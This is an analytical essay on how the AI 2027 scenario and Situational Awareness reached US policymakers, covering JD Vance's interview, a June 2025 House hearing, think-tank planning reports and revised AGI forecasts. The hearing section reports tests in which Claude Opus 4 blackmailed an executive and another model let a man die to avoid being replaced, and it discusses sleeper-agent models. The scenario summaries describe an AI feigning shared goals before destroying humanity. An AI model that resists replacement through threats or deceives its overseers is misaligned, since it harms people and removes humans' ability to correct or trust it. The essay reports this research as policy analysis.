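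The essay also shows that the first readers had misjudged the dates. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031. The Center for AI Policy had warned of a possible catastrophe "in just two years", earlier than any of these medians. By November the three had moved their medians to 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. They and Kapoor and colleagues agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's side agreed "only barely".

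Because both groups expect nearly the same things to happen until the end of the decade, several years of ordinary progress will do little to help officials tell which of them is right. The two groups are working together on measurements that might settle the question sooner.

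## May and June 2025: AI 2027 reaches the vice-president and Congress

US Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a conservative New York Times columnist, that he had read AI 2027. Douthat's podcast released their conversation on 21 May 2025, seven weeks after AI 2027 came out. Vance's own statement is much better evidence than the reports of unnamed officials passing *Situational Awareness* around. Five weeks later, at a House committee hearing on AI and China, several members talked about AGI or superintelligence, but nobody mentioned either work.

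### What Vance had read

Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, interviewed Vance in Rome shortly after the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV. He spent most of the hour on religion, immigration and tariffs before turning to AI. He asked Vance how likely he thought a profound economic revolution was while he and Trump were in office. He also asked how much Vance worried about the harm AI might do, since the podcast's previous guest had predicted "imminent AI-driven doom".

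Vance expected much less upheaval than that. He said people had once predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but there are more tellers now than then. He thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and concentrate on the last few miles of a delivery. When Douthat remarked that this was a slow pace of change compared with current predictions, Vance agreed.

Vance worried less about AI's effect on the economy than about nearly everything else. Young people were already dating less, which he blamed partly on apps, and he feared that teenagers would get used to chatbots built to keep them hooked and then find other people disappointing. He had talked to the pope about this that day. He also feared a world "where there is no cybersecurity" and bank accounts are no longer safe, and AI-driven trouble in space that could disable communications. Then he said, "I actually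 read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the episode.

Vance never gave the paper's title, so Marcus is slightly wrong to write that he name-checked AI 2027. But there is little doubt that he meant it. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had questioned six days earlier under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, without qualification, that Vance read AI 2027. It is less clear how much he read. Nothing he said to Douthat required knowing the details of the plot, and a busy politician might describe an aide's summary in the same words.

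### A pause, if China pauses too

Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether the People's Republic of China (PRC) would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, and that he hoped the Church would.

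People who wanted the scenario to change minds in Washington disagreed about whether this was good news. Some compared Vance's answer with what they would have expected from him. American officials had treated each new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and Vance had taken a hard line at a summit in Paris that February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said there, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He had also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might only want to crush future competitors. Three months later he said he didn't know whether the government could pause, which at least left the possibility open. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, called it a pleasant surprise that Vance had read the scenario.

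Others thought the scenario had failed, because Vance had read a story in which racing China leads to human extinction and his first thought about stopping was still that China might win. They argued that officials who have to choose between a pause and beating China will always choose beating China, so a story that offers them this choice may only make them more opposed to regulation.

The transcript supports the optimists less than they hoped. Douthat, the interviewer, brought up the pause and used the phrase "arms race" before Vance did. None of the worries Vance volunteered was about AI systems with aims of their own, the main danger in AI 2027. His view of jobs is also hard to reconcile with the scenario. Mowshowitz objected that week that such arguments hold only until AI can also do the work that displaced workers would move to. AI 2027 predicts that this will happen within a few years.

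Still, the pessimists read too much into one answer. Vance's question, whether China would pause too, is a good one, and the committee in AI 2027 faces much the same question when it decides what to do with Agent-4. Someone who took the whole story seriously could easily come away asking it.

Even an official persuaded by AI 2027 might answer as he did, as a rough example shows. Suppose an official puts the expected loss from racing at 25, from pausing alone at 45, and from a pause that both countries keep at 10. A pause is then worthwhile only if the chance that China joins it is above 57%. Suppose the official then reads AI 2027 and decides that AI is far more likely to escape control. The loss from racing rises to 55, and the loss from pausing alone rises to 65, because a system that escaped control in China would also harm Americans. A pause is now worthwhile if the chance that China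 joins it is above 18%. An official who puts that chance at 10% will still refuse to pause, despite being much more worried about the danger.

So Vance's answer can't show whether the scenario changed his estimate of the risk, but it suggests that stories about the danger of AI will have limited effect on officials like him unless someone also explains how the United States could tell that China had stopped. A witness at the June hearing tried to start a discussion of that question.

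### The hearing of 25 June

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studies competition with China. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by calling AI the centre of a new Cold War. The three witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall, who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

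No one mentions Situational Awareness, AI 2027, Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo in the spoken record of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Four members used the terms AGI or superintelligence, and a fifth, Nathaniel Moran, described AI that does its own research. Most of the five said where their worries came from.

| Member | What the member raised | Source the member gave |
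|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | AGI that breaks loose from human control | *The Matrix*, and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | AI that blackmails an engineer, and the mistakes Congress might make about AGI | Clark's newsletter |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Superintelligence as the prize in an arms race | None |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | China, Russia or the United States losing control of its own AI | Beall's testimony and "many experts" |
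| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | AI that carries out its own research and development | None |

Anthropic's experiments came up more often than any forecast. In one, the company's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional firm. Its emails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to expose him. Clark told the committee that this was an extreme test and that Anthropic hadn't seen such behaviour in the real world. He assured Dunn that there was no need to worry, because American companies publish this research. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for months and then change. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to find, and that checking a single model for them would take an Anthropic team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied.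 Krishnamoorthi brought up another test, in which a model let a man die to avoid being replaced. Unlike a long scenario, an experiment like this takes a legislator only two sentences to describe, and the company that ran it was there to confirm the result.

Clark also told the committee that he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" to be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, and that it was hard to convey how little time they had. His date was earlier than the median forecast of Kokotajlo or any co-author who had published one. A member who left believing in short timelines could have got that belief from Clark that morning rather than from AI 2027. Members should perhaps have been more cautious about his forecast because his company, Anthropic, was trying to build the technology and wanted the government to buy and use more AI.

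Moran came closest to the argument that the two works share. He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways people can't control, and asked how the United States could use this while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system designing its own successor if that system occasionally resorts to blackmail. Moran then asked for a red line, and Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system can build its successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed. His agreement is striking from a Republican legislator, because it treats the start of an intelligence explosion as the moment of danger. But the idea is decades older than either work, and Moran didn't say where he had come across it.

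Torres's argument, by contrast, closely resembled Aschenbrenner's. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He also complained that China had added about eight times as much power capacity as the United States in 2024, and Aschenbrenner had warned about Chinese power stations too. But Torres could have made both points without the essays. The congressional commission had put the Manhattan Project comparison in an official report seven months earlier, and the two parties had been arguing about clean-energy tax credits for years.

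Clark accepted only part of the comparison. He said the Manhattan Project began inside the government, whereas private companies had built frontier AI. But he wanted the energy and computing power for it to be in the United States, and he thought the most powerful systems should eventually be developed under "the full U.S. security umbrella". Aschenbrenner wanted something similar for the labs, though Clark did not call for a government-led project. Another member, Zach Nunn, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" without mentioning AGI.

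Two days after the hearing, the AI newsletter Transformer wrote in *Washington is waking up to AGI* that the members had shown "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". The phrase wasn't a reference to Aschenbrenner, and the article credits neither *Situational Awareness* nor *AI 2027* with the change. The writer admitted that the optimism might be wishful thinking. Interest in AI risk had also surged in the spring of 2023, and Congress now seemed ready to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, although the Senate rejected that measure a few days later.

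### Beall's two races

Beall was the witness most likely to know Aschenbrenner's essays, because he had co-founded Gladstone AI, which in its April report credited Aschenbrenner with popularising a national superintelligence project. In his testimony he referred only to a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive before anyone was ready. That description fits both Situational Awareness and AI 2027, but also much of what people at the AI companies were saying at the time.

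His main point was that the United States is in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance and military and political advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other is towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because whoever builds such a system may lose control of it. He wrote more bluntly that nobody could win the second race, only survive it.

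Aschenbrenner doesn't separate the two, because he expects a long American lead to provide both victory and time for safety. AI 2027 is closer to Beall's view. The committee in the story sees Agent-4 as an asset in a contest with China, and in the race ending this leads the committee to ignore signs that Agent-4 has its own goals.

But both races involve the same companies, chips and data centres. Beall called for "deregulation and acceleration" in the commercial race, and wanted AI to help make the armed forces twice as lethal at half the cost. Money and fewer rules would help American companies sell better products, but would probably also bring automated AI research closer. Beall told the committee that only relative speed counts, so the United States could accelerate while also slowing China down. That would protect an American lead, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to learn how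 to control superintelligence.

His red line is a better answer. Companies could compete freely until their systems could build their own successors, and the government would test the systems closely from then on. But someone would have to notice when a company crossed that line, and the moment may not be obvious, because the AI 2027 team and its main critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, both expect the automation of AI research to be gradual. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons, which would at least give officials some measurements to work with.

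Beall also suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, with limits that each side could verify. This was the closest anyone at the hearing came to answering Vance, because if each government could check the other's data centres, an American president wouldn't have to guess whether China had paused. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted something similar to the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses of AI. Mahnken thought governments were very far from any such agreement because nobody yet knew how AI would develop. Aschenbrenner had called an AI safety treaty fanciful, so on this point Beall and Moulton were closer to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, whether or not they had read it.

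### How the scenario travelled

It is unclear how AI 2027 reached Vance. He told Douthat that he hadn't heard the podcast, so he didn't find it that way. He could have found the scenario online, where it was free and widely discussed, or a friend or staff member could have sent it to him. A think tank could also have sent it, but nothing he said suggests that one did.

The national press spread the scenario. Douthat introduced Kokotajlo to a large audience at the New York Times, and Marcus complained that the newspaper had praised a work of fiction. Such coverage makes officials more likely to have heard of a work, but it is weak evidence of which of them read it. Axios wrote that the scenario also drew attention among AI researchers, who talk to officials and sometimes go to work for them.

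Kokotajlo and his colleagues could also reach officials more directly, through tabletop exercises in which participants play governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and make decisions as a crisis develops. They had already used such exercises to write the scenario. An official who took part would have had to decide whether to slow down with China close behind, which might be more persuasive than reading about somebody else's decision. It is unclear whether any serving officials took part, or whom Kokotajlo's team briefed in private that spring. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate himself in 2026.

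Advocacy groups left more of a public record. The Center for AI Policy had endorsed the scenario, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had held its debate in Washington two weeks before the Vance interview was released. Both groups worked to influence policy, and congressional staff may well have read the endorsement or attended the debate. But Vance didn't mention either group to Douthat, and no one at the June hearing did either.

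Think tanks appear to have done less to spread AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland appeared on Lawfare's podcast, but CSET didn't hold its workshop until July, after Vance had read the scenario. Several authors had worked with policy organisations, and former colleagues could have passed it on without leaving a record.

At the June hearing, Beall did cite think-tank research. A study by the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth around $2 billion, into China the year before. The figure was immediately useful to Moolenaar, who had just introduced a bill on tracking chips. AI 2027, a scenario about the end of the decade, gave the committee no such figure and proposed no bill for it to support.

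Mahnken, the only witness from a think tank, showed little interest in AGI. Dunn asked him what mistakes Congress might make in an AGI world, and he replied that it could leave everything to the free market or regulate too much. His most relevant warning was that adversaries would target data centres, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued in March. He also feared that Chinese commanders might trust AI's advice too much and start a war they couldn't win. Jim Mitre of RAND had been much more willing to discuss AGI when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March, but that was before AI 2027 came out.

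### Comparison with Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essays seem to have spread in much the same way. They appeared free online, officials reportedly passed them around, and policy writers such as Trent Kannegieter responded to essays people were already discussing. Gladstone did not restate the argument in its own report until ten months after the essays appeared, when the idea of a government project was already familiar in Washington.

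The best-documented endorsement from anyone close to the incoming Trump administration came from Ivanka Trump, who had praised the essays on social media by November 2024. She had advised her father in his first term but didn't take a job in his second. It is unclear whether anyone who took office in 2025 had endorsed the essays beforehand.

Aschenbrenner's argument closely resembles a recommendation that a congressional commission made to Congress, but no commissioner is on record as having read him. Vance, by contrast, said he had read AI 2027, but the views he then expressed differ from it on the speed of change and hardly touch on its central danger.

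The public record probably understates what think tanks did, because it includes interviews and social-media posts but usually not conversations between think-tank analysts and Senate aides. It may also miss other readers of AI 2027. Vance mentioned the scenario only because Douthat had just interviewed its lead author. An official who read it the same month but was never asked about it would have left no evidence.

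## July 2025 to January 2026: planning reports and a postponed forecast

In the second half of 2025, American think tanks urged officials to prepare for AGI without committing to a year for its arrival. Over the same months, the AI 2027 team postponed its forecast by about three years. Policy researchers made little use of AI 2027 or of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, which had been out for more than a year. Of four planning documents that grew out of work done in 2025, only a Canadian one clearly cites both, and only in passing.

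### Planning for the worst case

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND wrote *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, for officials who don't know which AI forecast to believe. It begins with three presidents whose plans failed. George W. Bush wanted fewer commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew him back in. Joe Biden hoped for predictable relations with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, but Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that each time, officials could see the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the hardest problems those trends might cause.

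They think AI could be even more disruptive. They warn that it could force decisions on leaders "this decade, if not during this presidential term", which ends in January 2029, but they don't predict a year for AGI. They ask people to make plans whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI.

Their three examples make planning look easier than it is, because all three are crises that happened. Officials could have worried about dozens of other trends that never became crises, and nobody can plan for all of them. AGI deserves more of their time than most potential crises, since some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

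Chorev and Predd also expect ideas that look infeasible today to seem obvious in hindsight. Aschenbrenner had predicted the same shift in opinion about The Project. The article is best treated as a parallel argument, because Chorev and Predd name neither him nor AI 2027 when they make this case, and Predd had already co-written the February paper that was the basis for the five problems Jim Mitre presented to the Senate.

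### Five papers on the race

In September, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers. Its contributors disagree about whether a fast race to AGI is more dangerous than a slow one.

Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments don't know how close their rivals are and may guess wrongly. She suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the problem, because companies and countries that fear losing will cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027. That is the only date the editors report in their introduction,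 and it is very close to Aschenbrenner's.

AI 2027 gives some reason to side with Brundage. In the story, the American committee is less willing to slow down because it knows that China is only months behind. A story can't prove that real governments would behave this way, but it does show that Kreps's argument works only if governments have accurate information about their rivals and find it reassuring.

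James Fearon's paper bears most directly on Aschenbrenner, who had suggested that superintelligence could defeat even nuclear deterrents. Fearon doubts this because a country that wanted to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike could never test its plan in real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its systems off from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country made far richer and stronger by AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

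If Fearon is right, even a long lead wouldn't be decisive, because the country in second place would still have a deterrent. Aschenbrenner could reply that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do against decoys, but that uncertainty would be an odd reason to stake the country's safety on winning.

Karl Mueller, who had helped write RAND's reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* in March, focuses, like Mitre, on what leaders believe. A government might attack a rival because it fears the rival is about to make its missiles useless, even if the rival never could. Mueller describes three ways to prevent this: protect the AGI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Threats to retaliate work badly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

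Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think arms control in its usual form would fail for AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear enrichment plant, but military and civilian AI often look identical, and telling them apart would expose a country's military and commercial secrets to outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and stay in profitable markets. The cartel would require less of governments than a safety treaty, but a government with a secret AGI project would have a strong reason to leave out the watermark.

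The volume's editors, who include Mitre and Predd, summarise all five papers without mentioning Aschenbrenner or AI 2027. They let each author define AGI. The chapters may still cite either work, but the editors do not use either to frame the debate.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants advised an American president during a race to AGI. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it called the threshold for AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The scenario only partly resembles The Project, because the state-led programme is Chinese, as the commissioner Michael Kuiken had feared, and the American company asks for help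 before the government has a plan. Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggestions, such as giving labs access to classified data, came close to the partnership Aschenbrenner wanted. Those who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back, while those who feared AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. RAND's published summary does not give a source for the scenario.

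### "Situational awareness" without Aschenbrenner

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and foreign policy think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, in November 2025. They argue that the government can manage the risks of AI without stifling the industry, and that a serious accident would harm the industry more than sensible preparation would. They cite the precedent of nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back for decades.

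They want the government to develop three abilities. The first, which they call "situational awareness", is officials' ability to tell what new AI systems can do and what that means for national security. The phrase has nothing to do with Aschenbrenner, but anyone who searches policy reports for the title of his essays will find this report and could easily mistake it for evidence of his influence.

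To improve that awareness, Egan and colleagues would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, coordinate work on AI risks across agencies. They also want Congress to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, and a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary agreements fail. The second ability they discuss is changing policy quickly, for which they want contingency plans. The third is responding to accidents, and they want agencies and companies to rehearse this together.

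They support this with figures on the pace of progress. GPT-4 could do programming tasks that take a person about five minutes, and GPT-5, two and a half years later, could do tasks that take more than two hours. But their case includes no date for AGI or an intelligence explosion, and none of their nine main recommendations covers guarding model weights, which Aschenbrenner considered urgent.

They write in a way that suits a government wary of regulation. Near the start they quote Vance's warning in Paris about "paralyzing" a promising technology with too many rules. By then he had also told Douthat that he had read AI 2027, and they could have used that remark to introduce the scenario to his administration. Their summary and introduction name neither AI 2027 nor Aschenbrenner. Even if the endnotes mention either work, the recommendations don't rely on it.

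### The workshop in Ottawa

The Canadian document reports on a workshop held on 26 March 2025, but it has a 2026 copyright and cites a paper from February 2026, so it came out after the other three. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario, ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. AI 2027 came out eight days after the workshop, so it is very unlikely to have shaped the discussion.

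In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota vary how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries lead. They chose five scenarios from the 30 combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of control and three possible numbers of leaders. In the mildest, AI barely improves after 2026, yet wider use transforms economies and helps criminals. In the worst, a superintelligence escapes human control. They chose extreme cases because governments neglect them.

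They think AGI or superintelligence might arrive within five years, and possibly within one or two. They argue that even a 5% chance of this within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

In the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Aschenbrenner as a source for the idea that governments might nationalise or merge the leading AI companies. They cite AI 2027 in a note listing seven studies that use scenarios. They do not examine either work's argument or use either work to support a recommendation.

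They make more use of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They quote its definition of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and suggest that governments consider agreeing in advance on how sabotage and retaliation would escalate, which is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed. None of the advice to governments can be traced as clearly to Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo.

The last scenario is much like the race ending of AI 2027. In both, an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims, earns their trust by doing useful work, and destroys humanity once it no longer needs people. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite other writers on AI risk for the main steps, some of whom had made these arguments before AI 2027 came out. The resemblance mostly reflects how common this story is among people who work on AI risk.

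### How far the dates moved

While these documents were being prepared for officials, the AI 2027 team was revising its forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already explained in their November note on the scenario's front page that 2027 wasn't their median. They published a full history of their forecasts in January 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It defines AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

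| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median year for AGI | Lifland's median year for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the team assumes, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years after publication, and Lifland pushed his back by about three and a half. These are large changes for nine months, but between 2021 and January 2026 Lifland's forecast moved 25 years earlier overall. Kokotajlo ended up close to his November 2020 forecast of a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030.

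He had also moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him that a gap would remain between doing well on tests and doing the real job. In November he wrote that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Lifland first changed his forecast in July, because of corrections to the team's forecasting model and what he calls "downlift", in which AI tools slow their users down instead of speeding them up.

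### The new model

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision at the end of December 2025, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model it published with AI 2027 had forecast a "superhuman coder" for 2027 or 2028. The new model forecast a similar milestone, AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, for 2032.

Both models start from METR's measurements of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can usually complete. The team extends the trend and guesses how long a horizon an AI would need to replace the coding staff. It then adjusts for the possibilities that money and chips become scarcer, that AI speeds up its own development, and that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

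The last adjustment can change a forecast by years. Suppose AI can do two-hour tasks today and needs to manage projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. That is ten doublings. If each takes six months, AI gets there in five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in a little over three years, and if each takes 10% more, in eight. Someone looking at only the first two or three doublings would struggle to tell which trend was real.

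METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out the same weakness in the actual model, where changing the setting for how the difficulty of doublings grows could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Its own model, with 8 settings instead of 33, gives a similar year, 2032, for the automation of nearly all AI research. That is mildly reassuring, although automating AI research is a different milestone from automating coding.

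The AI Futures Project says it postponed its forecast more because of better modelling than because of new evidence about AI. Much of the change came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding, which brought the team closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. The revision therefore suggests that the original model was wrong, and critics could fairly say that a frightening date had rested partly on a mistake. It isn't good evidence that AI progress had slowed.

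In April 2025 the old model gave Lifland a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he suspected it had undiscovered errors and put his own median at 2030. He made the same kind of adjustment to the new model's result, moving it from late 2030, with his settings, to mid-2032. He was still very unsure, giving a 10% chance that AI would replace a coding staff by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't do so until after 2085.

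Kokotajlo noticed a "clash" between the new model and his own sense that fully automated coding was less than five years away. He mostly went with the model, though he said he didn't trust it very much. Neither man had ruled out 2027. The team moved its dates again in 2026.

### What the headlines made of it

Several publications reported the change as a failed prediction. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed his forecast of the "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc reported that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that several articles had compared its old estimate of the most likely year with a new median or a new model result.

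That comparison makes the delay look bigger than it was. Going from 2027 to December 2030 suggests a change of about three and a half years, a year more than the change in Kokotajlo's median. Some articles also presented results based on Lifland's settings, the default on the team's website, as Kokotajlo's view. Because AI 2027 has a year in its title, the team should have expected readers to hold it to that year. The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website.

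It is unclear whether White House advisers used the new dates to argue that imminent AGI had been disproved, though the headlines made that argument easier to make. Nobody could have disproved a forecast about 2027 in January 2026. Quoting Kokotajlo would not have supported the argument either, because he still thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

The delay may also have mattered politically, because it moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from Trump's term into his successor's. A president with two years of appointments, budgets and elections ahead can easily leave such a problem to the next president.

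### Which advice depends on 2027

The AI Futures Project answers that AGI "might be built soon", so governments should be ready. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop preparing altogether, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or on what. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, useful in most futures, from "necessary bets", useful in only one or a few. They want governments to start both now because they think the cost is modest compared with the danger.

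The cost isn't always modest. Suppose a country would lose 100 if AGI arrived in the next five years while it was unprepared, and that either of two measures would reduce the loss by 10. One is a small office that tests AI systems and costs 0.2, and the other is an emergency national programme that costs 4. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in that time, each measure has an expected benefit of 5, so both are worthwhile. If a new forecast cuts the chance to 25%, the benefit falls to 2.5 and only the office is still worth its cost, as it would be even at 5%. Someone who thinks the loss could be far more than 100 might still want the programme, so part of the disagreement is about the size of the danger, which a forecast of dates can't settle.

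The case for government testing and whistleblower protection, like the case for the office, hardly changes if AGI arrives a few years later. Egan and colleagues could recommend these measures without committing to a year for AGI, since existing systems already need testing. In the same month, the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor jointly backed similar measures, despite disagreeing by decades about the timing.

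A delay helps the security of model weights because it leaves more time to build secure data centres. Suppose one takes four years to build and work began in January 2026. It would open in January 2030, which is probably too late under Kokotajlo's April 2025 median forecast but probably in time under the one he gave nine months later. An official who had seen no point in starting would now have a reason to do so.

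The case for chip controls, by contrast, depends on when AGI arrives. In 2024 the congressional commission cited an estimate that China was about five years behind in making the most advanced chips. Restricting sales to China could therefore matter a great deal if AGI arrived in 2027. By 2035, Lifland's new median, China might be making good enough chips of its own. The restrictions could still slow China down in the meantime, but it would be much harder to argue that they would decide who reaches AGI first.

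A later date weakens the case for the Project most. A government can justify emergency contracts and first claim on the country's chips for two or three years, but sustaining them for ten would be expensive and would give rivals much longer to sabotage the work. Aschenbrenner could answer that a delay gives China time to build power stations and steal algorithms, so the United States should hurry anyway. He may be right about China, but that is an argument for energy policy and better security. The case for putting the labs under government direction depended on the idea that an intelligence explosion was about to begin.

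If AGI is further off, an immediate pause is also harder to justify, but preparing for a later one is more useful. Vance had asked whether China would stop if the United States did, and neither government had a reliable way to verify that the other had stopped. Developing one could take years of technical work and negotiation. Five extra years might be enough to develop something like Vaynman and Volpe's standards, if governments used the time.

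They would have less time once coding was automated. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, and a 30% chance that it would within one. An agency that waited until coding was automated to hire its experts might not finish hiring them before superintelligence arrived.

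## February to December 2026: a faster forecast, a new proposal and Senate testimony

In April 2026 the AI 2027 team moved its forecast earlier, reversing about half of the postponement that had made headlines three months before. In July it published its first policy proposal, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. By then OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems, so legislators had a real incident to discuss as well as a forecast.

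### How the authors graded AI 2027

On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with what actually happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 that they moved half as fast. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so a plain average would have given that category the most weight. They therefore averaged within each category first and then across the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Although they were grading their own work, they put this result in the headline rather than the higher plain average (75%)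 or median (84%).

Lifland and Kokotajlo turned the pace into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in its story AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that range becomes about 32 to 51 months, so the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

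The individual results were uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, AI 2027 had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading companies reached it in the scenario.

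METR's time horizon matters most to the team's forecasts, and its score depends on which prediction it is compared with. The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that led to AI coders in 2027, which would put the scenario on schedule. But the team had published a graph with an error in it, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, which would make the scenario about 50% too fast.

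The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was also low because the original starting estimate was too high. METR later found in a controlled trial that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it hadn't known of this study in April 2025 and had overestimated the speedup at that time. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its mistaken estimate for the starting point. One of the graders seems to have made the same point in a comment at Second Thoughts, a newsletter, writing that the low score came mostly from revising the starting point and was weaker evidence about the rate of growth. That explanation is fair, but the starting point was part of the forecast.

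Self-grading causes more trouble where there are no numbers. AI 2027 has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months. They didn't name the leading company, and a reader asked how they could grade the prediction without naming it. The error matters for policy too, because a company a few weeks ahead can hardly stop for months to check its systems without falling behind.

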